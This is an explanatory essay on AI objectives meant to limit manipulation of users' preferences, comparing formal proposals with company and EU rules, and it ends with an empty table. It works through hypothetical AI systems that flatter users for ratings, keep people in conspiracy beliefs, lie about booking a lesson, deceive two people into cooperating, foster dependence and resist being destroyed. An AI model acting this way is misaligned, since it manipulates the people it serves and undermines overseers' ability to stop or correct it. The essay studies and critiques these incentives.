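In Ana's case, winning her approval nets 9.5 and real help nets 3. Suppose winning her approval changes her by 1 unit. Learning the violin affects what she enjoys, so real help changes her too, but only by 0.5 units.

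| Price per unit, $k$ | Wins her approval | Helps her | Does nothing | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 3 | 0 | Wins her approval |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Wins her approval |
| 8 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | Wins her approval |
| 11 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0 | Does nothing |
| 14 | −4.5 | −4 | 0 | Does nothing |

Help scores higher than manipulation only when $3 - 0.5k > 9.5 - k$, which requires $k > 13$. But help scores worse than doing nothing once $k$ exceeds 6. The AI therefore manipulates her when $k$ is below 9.5 and does nothing when it is above, so no value of $k$ makes it help her.

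The AI's choice depends on how much each option gains per unit of change. Manipulation gains 9.5 per unit and help gains 6, so as the penalty per unit rises, help stops being worthwhile before manipulation does. If help changed Ana by only 0.3 units, it would gain 10 per unit, and the AI would choose it at a penalty between about 9.3 and 10. A developer would need luck to set the penalty in that range. The help that matters most to people, such as teaching or therapy, also often changes them a lot.

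The penalty fails here because it is the same for every kind of change. If it were 8 per unit for flattery and 1 per unit for what Ana learns from her lessons, help would score 2.5 and flattery 1.5. But to set those rates, someone has to decide which changes are acceptable, and the penalty was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### Using the preferences people would have had anyway

The baseline can also supply the preferences that judge the AI. Carroll and colleagues call this natural shifts reward:

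$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

At each step, the objective scores what happens according to each state of mind the person might have been in without the AI, and weights each score by the probability of that state. The AI can't affect those probabilities, so it gains nothing by making the person easier to please.

If Bob starts with no interest in conspiracy theories, he would have stayed that way without the AI, so the AI leaves him alone. Initial reward gives the same result. The two objectives differ if Bob is already a believer when the AI meets him. Without the AI, he would judge the first step as a believer and the other nine as his natural self.

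| What the AI does over ten steps | Scored by the believer's preferences | Scored by the preferences he would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows conspiracy content | 1,000 | −800 |
| Shows it once, then stops | −800 | 190 |
| Does nothing | −1,000 | −10 |

Under the initial reward objective, the AI keeps Bob a believer permanently. With natural shifts reward, it shows him one last item, which the believer would have liked, and then leaves him alone to recover. That item keeps him a believer for one more step, during which he hates being left alone, but the objective scores the step as if he had already recovered.

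This objective also suits Charlie, who would eventually have questioned his unhealthy patterns of thought anyway. It does much less for someone who would never have questioned them without help. Diana would have stayed tired on her couch, so the AI never nudges her to exercise. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet, so the AI still makes him a poet, and he is unhappy. Preferences that develop without AI are not always good guides, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that an AI designed this way does not try to improve them.

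### Forbidding change, or letting every version object

Because Derek's case shows that an AI can have a reason to change someone even when her new preferences don't count, Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding change altogether. The AI maximizes real-time reward, but only among policies that satisfy

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\xi^\theta$ is the person's sequence of cognitive states. This blocks every influence incentive by definition. In most of their examples, it also leaves the AI nothing to do. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so the rule could stop Ana's assistant from telling her that her brother has agreed to meet.

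Their own preferred alternative, ParetoUD, allows influence that nobody would object to. "Nobody" here means no version of the same person. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total as scored throughout by state of mind $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one version's standards without being worse by another's.

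Bob's natural self scores each item of conspiracy content at −100 and inaction at 10, so he rejects any policy that ever shows him such content. His believer self would love to see it, but one self's approval can't override another's objection, so the AI does nothing. This holds whichever state Bob starts in, so ParetoUD doesn't lock him in as a believer. The AI also takes no action with Diana, because her tired self objects to the nudge.

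In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably often recommend it. Inaction does always pass, but the rule also requires Pareto efficiency, which rules out inaction whenever another passing policy is better for at least one version of the person and worse for none. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often the versions disagree.

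The reachable versions of a person may disagree more as AI improves. A version is reachable if some policy could produce it, even one that nobody would use. If an AI could hypnotize Ana into loathing music, the Ana who loathes music would get a veto over her violin lessons. A more capable AI could produce more such versions, and each new version can shrink the set of permitted policies but never expand it. A developer could exclude the versions that only manipulation would produce, but would then need a test for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the vetoes rule out every action, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system.

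### Ignoring what works through the person

An objective can also remove an AI's reason to change people deliberately without penalizing the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving an AI no credit for results it gets by changing the person. They first separate out the "delicate" part of the world, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their main example is a user's preferences.

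The method has four steps. The designer decides what is delicate and draws a diagram of what causes what. She chooses a default action and predicts how the delicate part would develop after it. The AI then scores each possible action as if the delicate part were going to develop in that default way, whatever the action would really do to it. Finally, it takes the action with the highest score. If $Z_a$ is how the delicate part develops after action $a$, and $\bar a$ is the default action, an ordinary objective scores $U(a, Z_a)$ and a path-specific objective scores

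$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him, while a path-specific agent calculates as if he will stay where he is, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long route. It doesn't plan to move him, but it still responds to changes in his position, so it takes the short route if he falls in for some other reason.

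This can succeed in Ana's case where the penalty fails. Suppose that her mood and her standards are delicate, and that all 10 points from flattery come from changing them. Flattery then scores 0 and still takes effort, so it nets −0.5. Suppose also that 2 of the 8 points from real help come from a growing love of practice, which the objective ignores. Help then scores 6 and nets 1 after effort, so the AI helps her. It would stop helping if more than 3 of the 8 points came from changes in Ana, which could easily be true of therapy.

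The result also depends on what counts as delicate. If Ana's beliefs about the AI's work don't count, the AI can still earn a high rating by lying about a lesson it forgot to book. If they do count, the AI gets no credit for telling her that it did book one, because her rating would depend on something it isn't allowed to affect. Farquhar and colleagues consider the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

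Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to predict the default. The most principled is to simulate a policy the designer trusts. A cruder way is to apply a rule for how people's preferences usually develop. The crudest is to assume preferences stay as they are, which makes sense only if they change little. This assumption would bring back lock-in for Bob the believer, since at every step the AI would find a believer and serve him. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effects the method needs, so designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

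A system can still influence people when it has no incentive to, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, assuming that users become more interested in whatever they see. All three defaults slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but none stopped it. Even a random recommender caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which narrows their tastes even if it has no incentive to do so.

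*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues more broadly that even if an AI's rewards matched a person's true utility, its recommendations would still change her preferences in unwanted ways and gradually reduce her control over her future. If so, giving an AI the right incentives isn't enough, and someone also has to measure how it affects people.

### A test on simulated users

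Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate and reduce a recommender's effect on users' preferences before deploying it. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, to infer how their preferences changed and predict how a new recommender would change them. They then used these predictions to train recommenders that shift preferences less.

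The researchers simulated their users, because nobody can check a prediction about a real person's inner preferences against the truth. Each user gradually shifted towards preferences that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. The researchers also made users more predictable if they held certain preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to steer users towards them. The network learned from 7,500 records of ten steps each.

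They used a recommender that picks content at random as the no-action baseline. Ideally, they would have used the preferences people would develop if people could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect such data.

The penalized objective gave equal weight to three measures: engagement by users' current preferences, and scores of the same choices by the preferences users started with and by those they would have developed with the random recommender. The table compares long-horizon recommenders that learned directly from the simulated users.

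| Measure | Unpenalized | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under the random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized recommender drove users' preferences into one narrow region and gave them almost nothing of value by their original standards. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The penalized recommender kept users much closer to both comparison points. Some of the rise in the total is unsurprising, since the researchers trained the recommender to increase the same total they used to judge it. Engagement fell by about 30%, a loss the researchers describe as slight but a company that sells advertising might not accept.

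A company would have to train with the network's predictions instead of the true preferences. Trained this way, the penalized recommender still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly and were nearly right for the penalized recommender, but they put the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company that used such a network to decide whether a system was safe enough to release could therefore badly underestimate the harm of a manipulative one.

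Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that real users would be more complicated and would probably require much more data. They also had to assume a formula for how people choose content given their preferences, though the predictions remained fairly accurate when that formula was somewhat wrong. They use "preference" to mean whatever explains someone's next click, so a person's ambitions could change completely without her preferences changing in this sense, if she kept clicking on the same kinds of article.

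### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as unavoidable, so they propose that an AI should improve a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A system that learns only about short-term wants may satisfy them but frustrate preferences in the other layers.

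The paper calls these limits meta-preferences, although they restrict an AI's policies and needn't match what any particular person wants. The table lists all five limits and how an optimizer might satisfy each one and still change Ana.

| Limit | What it requires | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little lasting conflict between the layers | Remove one side of the conflict, such as her wish to make peace with her brother |
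| Reflective endorsement | Little regret at the end | Change what she regrets |
| Bounded influence | Limited and gradual departure from a baseline | Spend the whole allowance on flattery |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that affect her preferences | Select true facts that lead where it wants |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More care to keep her options open when her preferences are unclear | Make her preferences simpler and clearer |

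The limits work better together than separately. Epistemic integrity stops the assistant from telling Ana that her brother is coming round when he isn't, and bounded influence stops it from changing her regrets overnight. But reflective endorsement, like final reward, relies on the preferences Ana has after the AI has influenced her, so it adds little protection against an AI that stays within the other limits.

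Bounded influence has an exact form. If $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the distance at time $t$ between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t$$

The first condition sets a budget for total influence, and the second prevents a large change at any one time. Because the budget counts the distance again at every step, lasting changes use up more of it. A permanent change of 0.1 uses 10 units over 100 steps, the same as a change of 1 that wears off after ten. A lifelong love of music could therefore use up more of the budget of Ana's tutor than flattery that she soon forgets.

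Comparing expected preferences can also miss some influence. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push a centrist far to the left or far to the right. On average he stays in the centre, so the formula records no influence, even though he is certain to end up an extremist. The rule that forbids all change avoids this problem because it compares all possible outcomes and their probabilities. A developer could fix bounded influence the same way.

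Kanwal and Tran offer a framework but no experiments. They leave open how to represent the layers, how to measure distance and how large the allowances should be, and say each choice involves judgements about what matters. They also propose that requirements grow with a system's influence, so a tool with brief and minor effects would need fewer safeguards than a companion someone talks to every day.

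### Hard limits and weighted penalties

Kanwal and Tran set limits that a system may not exceed, whereas the 2022 recommender traded engagement against influence. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that some requirements should never be traded off. A helpful answer, for example, doesn't make a privacy violation acceptable. In their view, treating an active constraint as one more weighted term "risks a category error". They don't want every objective to be a constraint, and they think a system has to work out from the context which ones are.

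A hard limit can make the AI choose to help Ana, which no penalty could do. If the AI may change her by at most 0.5 units, it cannot win her approval, because that would change her by 1 unit. The best remaining option is to help her, which changes her by 0.5 units.

This works only if the limit applies to the actual change in her. If it applies to the expected change, the AI can win her approval with a probability of one half and otherwise do nothing. That changes her by 0.5 units on average and nets 4.75, which is more than help nets. The AI might also find milder flattery that changes her by 0.5 units and nets more than 3. A hard limit caps the amount of manipulation, but below the cap the AI will still manipulate her whenever that scores better.

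Hard limits are also difficult to apply under uncertainty. Almost anything an assistant says has a small chance of changing someone's life, so a rule that allowed no risk of a large change would forbid nearly all conversation. A developer would have to permit some probability of exceeding the limit, and an optimizer would use as much of that probability as helped it score higher on its objective. Even so, the developer can state in advance how much risk she accepts, whereas under a weighted penalty the amount of influence depends on how much it would raise the AI's score.

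### Choosing a baseline and measuring change

Any flaw in a baseline carries over to the designs that rely on it. In the 2022 simulations, users of the random recommender also drifted, in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them, so a random feed is not the same as no influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor may be a human tutor. They also suggest that a no-intervention baseline may protect the wrong thing when someone's existing path leads to addiction or violence. Such a baseline could protect Celie's abusive marriage, for example.

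Baselines also get harder to estimate over time. After Ana has used an assistant for ten years, nobody knows what she would have been like without it. A developer could reset the baseline every month to Ana as she is then, but each month's permitted change would become part of the next baseline. With an allowance of 0.5 units a month, the assistant could change her by 6 units in a year without violating the limit in any monthly check.

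Measuring the change is no easier. If developers measure it as distance in a model of a person's preferences, a new taste for jazz may count as much as a new indifference to her brother. Developers could ask people what matters most to them, but Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering such questions. They could instead compare the choices a person would make in a fixed situation, but an AI might then change her in ways that don't affect those choices.

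Limits on how much a system influences each person can miss its effects on a whole population. Suppose the system may raise each user's chance of voting for a party by one percentage point. With 10 million users who vote, it could add about 100,000 expected votes without exceeding the limit for anyone. People can also become more alike without any one of them changing much. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individual creative work but made the results less diverse overall. People also influence each other, so Ana's baseline already includes whatever the system has done to her friends.

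### Changing what people agree to

A developer could exempt changes that the person has asked for, which would distinguish Ana's violin lessons from flattery. Suppose she has agreed to the lessons, so that help nets its full 3. The AI might still persuade her that she needs encouragement more than criticism and get her to agree to constant praise. If the persuasion changes her by 0.2 units and the praise is then exempt, manipulation nets $9.5 - 0.2k$, so help nets more once the penalty per unit of change, $k$, exceeds 32.5. This is an improvement, since without the exemption the AI never helped her at any value of $k$. But if the AI finds a subtler approach that changes her by only 0.02 units, or is measured as changing her by only 0.02, $k$ has to exceed 325.

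Carroll and colleagues suggest a more direct way to represent meta-preferences. A person's reward function could score changes in her state of mind as well as what happens in the world. Ana could then give a large negative score to losing her love of the violin and a positive score to becoming more patient with her brother. The AI would no longer need a general rule about how much change is too much, because she would have said which changes she minds. But the AI could first alter how she scores those changes. The developer could prevent this by fixing her scores at the start, but that would hold her to her earlier views on how she should change.

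## Autonomy and human power as goals in themselves

The limits on influence discussed so far all restrain an AI that is pursuing some measure of welfare. A developer could instead drop the welfare measure and have the AI increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. Ana's assistant would then get credit only for what she was able to do, not for her happiness, her satisfied desires or her ratings.

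### Control over later states

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this ability, which they called empowerment:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\pi} I(a; s')$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s'$ is a later state of the world, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the later state. The formula takes the maximum over every way $\pi$ of choosing actions, so it measures how much someone could control, whether or not she does. If Ana has eight possible actions and each reliably leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is 3 bits. It is 0 if all eight lead to the same outcome, or if many outcomes are possible but her actions don't affect which one occurs.

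*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to build assistants that help people without inferring their goals. Such an assistant removes obstacles and leaves the person to reach her goal herself.

Empowerment is hard to calculate because it depends on everything a person could do. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced it with effective empowerment, which measures the same information under the person's actual behaviour. They tested an assistant with this objective in the cooking game Overcooked, alongside a simulated player trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the player's reward. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, increasing effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for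 people's average reward. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which isn't true of real goals.

An AI could raise a person's effective empowerment by making their habits less regular. If Ana picks up her violin at nine every morning without fail, her action at nine carries no information, so her effective empowerment at that moment is 0.

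### The number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that controlling states is not the same as being able to attain goals. Their metric of an individual's power is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_h} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The person is $h$ and the present state of the world is $s$. A goal $g$ is any condition the person might want the world to be in, and $\mathcal{G}_h$ is the set of all such goals. $C_h^g(s)$ is the probability that she would attain $g$ if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so a reliable option counts for more than several unreliable ones. With $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, two certain goals add up to 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 1. The logarithm turns the total into bits, so someone who can choose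 among eight certain goals has 3 bits of power.

The table applies this to Ana, using invented probabilities and starting with only four possible goals. She can certainly listen to the radio or take her evening walk. She has a 10% chance of learning to play the violin well and a 10% chance of making peace with her brother.

| What the AI does | Sum of squared probabilities | Ana's power in bits |
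|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| Replaces her desire to play with a desire for the radio | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| Raises both 10% chances to 80% | 3.28 | 1.71 |
| Makes two more goals certain, neither of which she cares about | 4.02 | 2.01 |

The second row shows the approach's main attraction. The AI gains nothing by editing Ana's desires, because the sum covers every goal she might have and gives no extra weight to the ones she has. The AI also doesn't need to work out what she wants, which Heitzig and Potham consider a hopeless task because people's goals change and behaviour doesn't uniquely reveal them. It does need a model of how she would act if she had each goal.

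To combine many people's power, they use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. The AI's objective then covers the future as well:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

This sums over all times $u$ from the present onwards. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes later times count for less, $\eta$ penalizes periods when people have little power, and $\rho$ penalizes uncertainty. The AI maximizes $L$ "softly": it usually picks actions with higher scores, but not always the highest. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximization because their metric probably misses some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximized it could badly damage those aspects.

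### What such an AI would do

In Heitzig and Potham's small models, an AI that maximized ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but theirs stops adding options when people start to choose badly. The best number of options is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably someone picks the option that serves her goal. With $\zeta = 2$, that is about 6 options when $\beta_h$ is 2 and 19 when it is 3.

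The AI also asks people to confirm their commands. In one example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the AI asks her to confirm once before it obeys. It makes binding promises about its behaviour too, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), contains the only simulation. A robot and a person were in a small grid, with a locked door between the person and her goal. The robot wasn't told her goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help, at least for one simulated person on one map.

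The same models also give the AI less welcome incentives. It may gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. It usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, since destruction would permanently remove its help. It may also deceive people. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each has a 75% chance of success if both cooperate, but either could do better by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Cooperating is the better choice for someone who expects the other to defect, so the AI makes both people falsely expect this, and both cooperate.

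Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power as the metric measures it. This is a weak defence of the deception because it assumes the metric captures everything that matters about power, which is the point in dispute. They also suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about how others will behave.

### Changing people to give them more power

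The AI has no direct reason to edit Ana's desires, but her power depends on her abilities, so it can still gain by changing those. Raising $\beta_h$ from 2 to 3, with the best number of options each time, increases her power from about 1.1 to 2.4 bits. Heitzig and Potham accept this incentive, and their earlier paper lists improving human cognition among its aims. The AI could do this by teaching Ana to think through a decision or by giving her a drug that made her more calculating, and the metric doesn't distinguish between the two. If loyalty to her brother would make her worse at pursuing some goals, the AI also has a reason to weaken that loyalty, even if she would never choose those goals. That would move her towards Rawls's "bare person", who is ready to give up any attachment.

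Other people affect what Ana can do, so the AI may change them too. She can reach more goals reliably if her brother always answers the phone and her teacher never cancels. Their own power counts too, which limits how much the AI would restrict them, but training them into dependable habits might reduce that power only slightly.

In the last row of Ana's table, two guaranteed options that mean nothing to her add more power than a large improvement in her chances with the violin and her brother. An AI could therefore meet its objective by surrounding people with easy, trivial choices, as long as it didn't confuse them.

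The AI could also make people dependent on it. The metric counts what Ana can do with the AI's help, so an AI that expects always to be there has little reason to teach her to manage alone. Dependence also makes the AI harder to stop. In an example where its help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100, the AI leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she will press it at any step is below about one in eleven. This threshold falls as the gap between her power with and without the AI widens. Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI assume that it could break down, or even turn against people, at any time. It would then have a reason to prepare them to manage without it, but the strength of that reason depends on the probability the developer assigns to these failures.

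### Someone who wants fewer options

Many people would gladly give up options for something they care about. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel wherever they like. The researchers don't want an assistant to obstruct such a choice, but they concede that one that maximizes empowerment might.

Heitzig and Potham analyse a more extreme case, in which an AI can give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. She can reach 100 goals while awake but only one in the coma. Having the pill slightly increases her power by giving her one more option, but taking it would destroy almost all of that power. With their settings, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that she will take it at any step is less than one in a million.

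Few people would object to that. But suppose that Miriam wants to take lifelong vows as a nun. She can reach 64 goals now. Contact with the convent would raise that to 65, but taking her vows would reduce it to 8. With the same settings, the AI would put her in touch with the convent only if the chance of her joining at any step was below about one in 45,000.

Heitzig and Potham argue that their AI eventually obeys commands, since otherwise people couldn't attain the goals behind them. But in their example, both possible commands end the interaction and so leave the person with the same number of options, whereas Miriam's request would leave her with fewer.

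A defender of the metric could say that the example leaves out some goals. Convent life may open up goals that nobody outside can reach, such as a lifetime of shared prayer. Marriage also gives each partner someone to rely on, which raises the score for the same reason that the AI's own promises do. But then the result depends on how finely someone divides up the goals. If each holiday destination counts as a goal and raising a child well counts as only one more, parenthood will look like a great loss of power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a set of goals can be distorted in this way. They suggest treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal, but the result then depends on whoever decides how detailed the model is.

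The paper also mentions a compromise, in which the AI gradually learns which goals people have and gives those more weight. If becoming a nun had most of the weight, the AI would help Miriam take her vows. But the AI could then also raise its score by editing her preferences so that she wanted something easier. Without the compromise, the metric doesn't depend on what she actually wants, so it avoids that incentive but puts no special value on her vocation.

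### Promoting autonomy and respecting it

Promoting autonomy means bringing about as much of it as possible, while respecting it means not violating anyone's autonomy, even when a violation would produce more autonomy overall. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick similarly distinguished minimizing the total violation of rights from treating rights as side constraints on what anyone may do.

An AI that promotes one person's power can easily reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in small simulated grids with movable boxes. The assistant learned to maximize the user's effective empowerment. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, it left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards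 the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing the bystander never helped the user.

An assistant that pursued the user's inferred goals was much worse for the bystander when it could also freeze him in place, disempowering him in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for the empowerment maximizer. The 27% may make the empowerment maximizer look better than it is, since a random assistant that could freeze people would presumably do so too.

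Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed him and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

Heitzig and Potham's formula protects people better than a plain sum. With $\xi = 1$, helping one other person who also has 1 bit can never justify reducing Ana from 1 bit to 0, which would take away her last choice between two goals. But if the AI reduces Ana to 0 and raises two such people to 3 bits, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so aggregate power rises. With $\xi = 10$, outweighing Ana's loss would take 1,024 such people, which is not many for a widely used AI. People with more power have less protection. With $\xi = 1$, the AI would cut Ana from 10 bits to 5 to raise a stranger from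 4 bits to 5.

Some redistribution of this kind may be fair, as when a government taxes the rich to pay for schools. But under the formula, it doesn't matter how the AI reduces Ana's power. The AI could lie to her, lock her in or manipulate her into giving something up, and the gain to others would count the same. The formula would also allow the AI to manipulate Ana to stop her from manipulating two of her friends. An AI that respected autonomy would have to protect the friends some other way or let her go ahead.

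Heitzig and Potham suggest that power could serve as a constraint instead of an objective. The AI would pursue its user's goals, but only through actions that don't reduce long-term aggregate power. Gains to some people could still offset losses to others, so this constraint doesn't ensure respect for each person. A developer could instead forbid the AI from reducing any individual's power. That would protect Ana from losing options for a stranger's benefit, but not from a lie that left her options intact. The developer would need a separate rule against deception.

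Constraints alone also give an AI no reason to help anyone. Celie's husband had left her with very little power, and an AI that merely avoided violating her autonomy could have done nothing to change that. A developer could have the AI promote people's power within constraints that protect each person, much like the earlier limits on influence. But a ban on reducing anyone's power would stop the AI from helping Miriam take her vows, unless she could waive the ban. If people could waive it, the AI would have a reason to seek waivers from those whose power it could reduce to increase someone else's, and the developer would have to make sure it hadn't manipulated them into agreeing.

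## Rules against manipulation in current AI systems

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published rules or thresholds for manipulation by their models, and EU law bans some of it. These are written in ordinary language, so unlike the formal limits on influence, they rely on someone to judge what counts as manipulation.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. The company uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. It applies to the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

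Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. It should avoid sycophancy, and it shouldn't encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. In a passage that Szczesny quotes, the constitution also forbids Claude to manipulate users psychologically, or to deceive them in ways that could seriously harm them or that they would object to.

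The rule on sycophancy covers flattering people to win their approval. Askell and colleagues also want people to return to Claude because it is valuable to them and not out of compulsion, which counts against creating feelings or cravings that keep them talking. They describe paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, which counts against imposing improvements on people. Because the rules describe behaviour, a reviewer can call a reply sycophantic without working out whether Claude planned it.

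The constitution is less clear about edited desires. If a year of conversations with an assistant has made Ana indifferent to the violin, she may sincerely endorse that assistant. Anyone who applies the test of reflective endorsement has to decide whether Ana's view before or after those conversations counts. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", and Alice's assistant did that by soothing her.

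OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for the models behind ChatGPT. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That promise has no condition about intent or harm, but it concerns what people do with the models. A passage in the February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), covers the models' own behaviour. Under it, the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. This would let Alice's assistant object to her diet but wouldn't require it to, and somebody would have to decide what her best interests are.

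When OpenAI published that version, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it also shared early results on how closely its models followed the Spec. About ten weeks later, it released the GPT-4o update that flattered people.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. The framework sets thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage.

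Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically block a release. Staff develop and test safeguards such as further training, monitoring and account moderation, then write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body decides whether to accept that argument. Frontier Risk's commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

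The framework classes manipulation as misuse, so its concern is with people who use a model's abilities to do harm. An assistant that learned to flatter Ana because flattery earned it high ratings would fall outside the framework's manipulation threshold, since nobody misused it. A product that made millions of people slightly easier to please would also fall outside it, unless the total harm was severe. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the framework has a second, lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such threshold for manipulation, though Google says it has other policies for less severe risks.

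### The European ban

The first ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers AI that uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour (quoted in *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, from the law-firm blog Inside Privacy). The second covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a practice falls under a ban only if it meets all of that ban's conditions, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

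A company can break the first ban without intending to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This avoids much of the difficulty of ascribing intent to a trained system, because a regulator who can show the effect doesn't have to prove that the model intended it. Lawyers may still argue about the word "purposefully". The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say and that each case must be assessed individually.

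Another law firm, Wiggin, lists some of the Commission's examples, including images that influence people who don't consciously see them, chatbots that impersonate others, and chatbots that exploit individual vulnerabilities to get people to adopt unhealthy habits or do dangerous things. The last example closely matches the therapy chatbot that learned to encourage simulated users to gamble.

The table applies Anthropic's rules and the European ban to four kinds of reshaping. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not decisions by Anthropic or a court.

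| What an assistant does | Kind of reshaping | Claude's constitution | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
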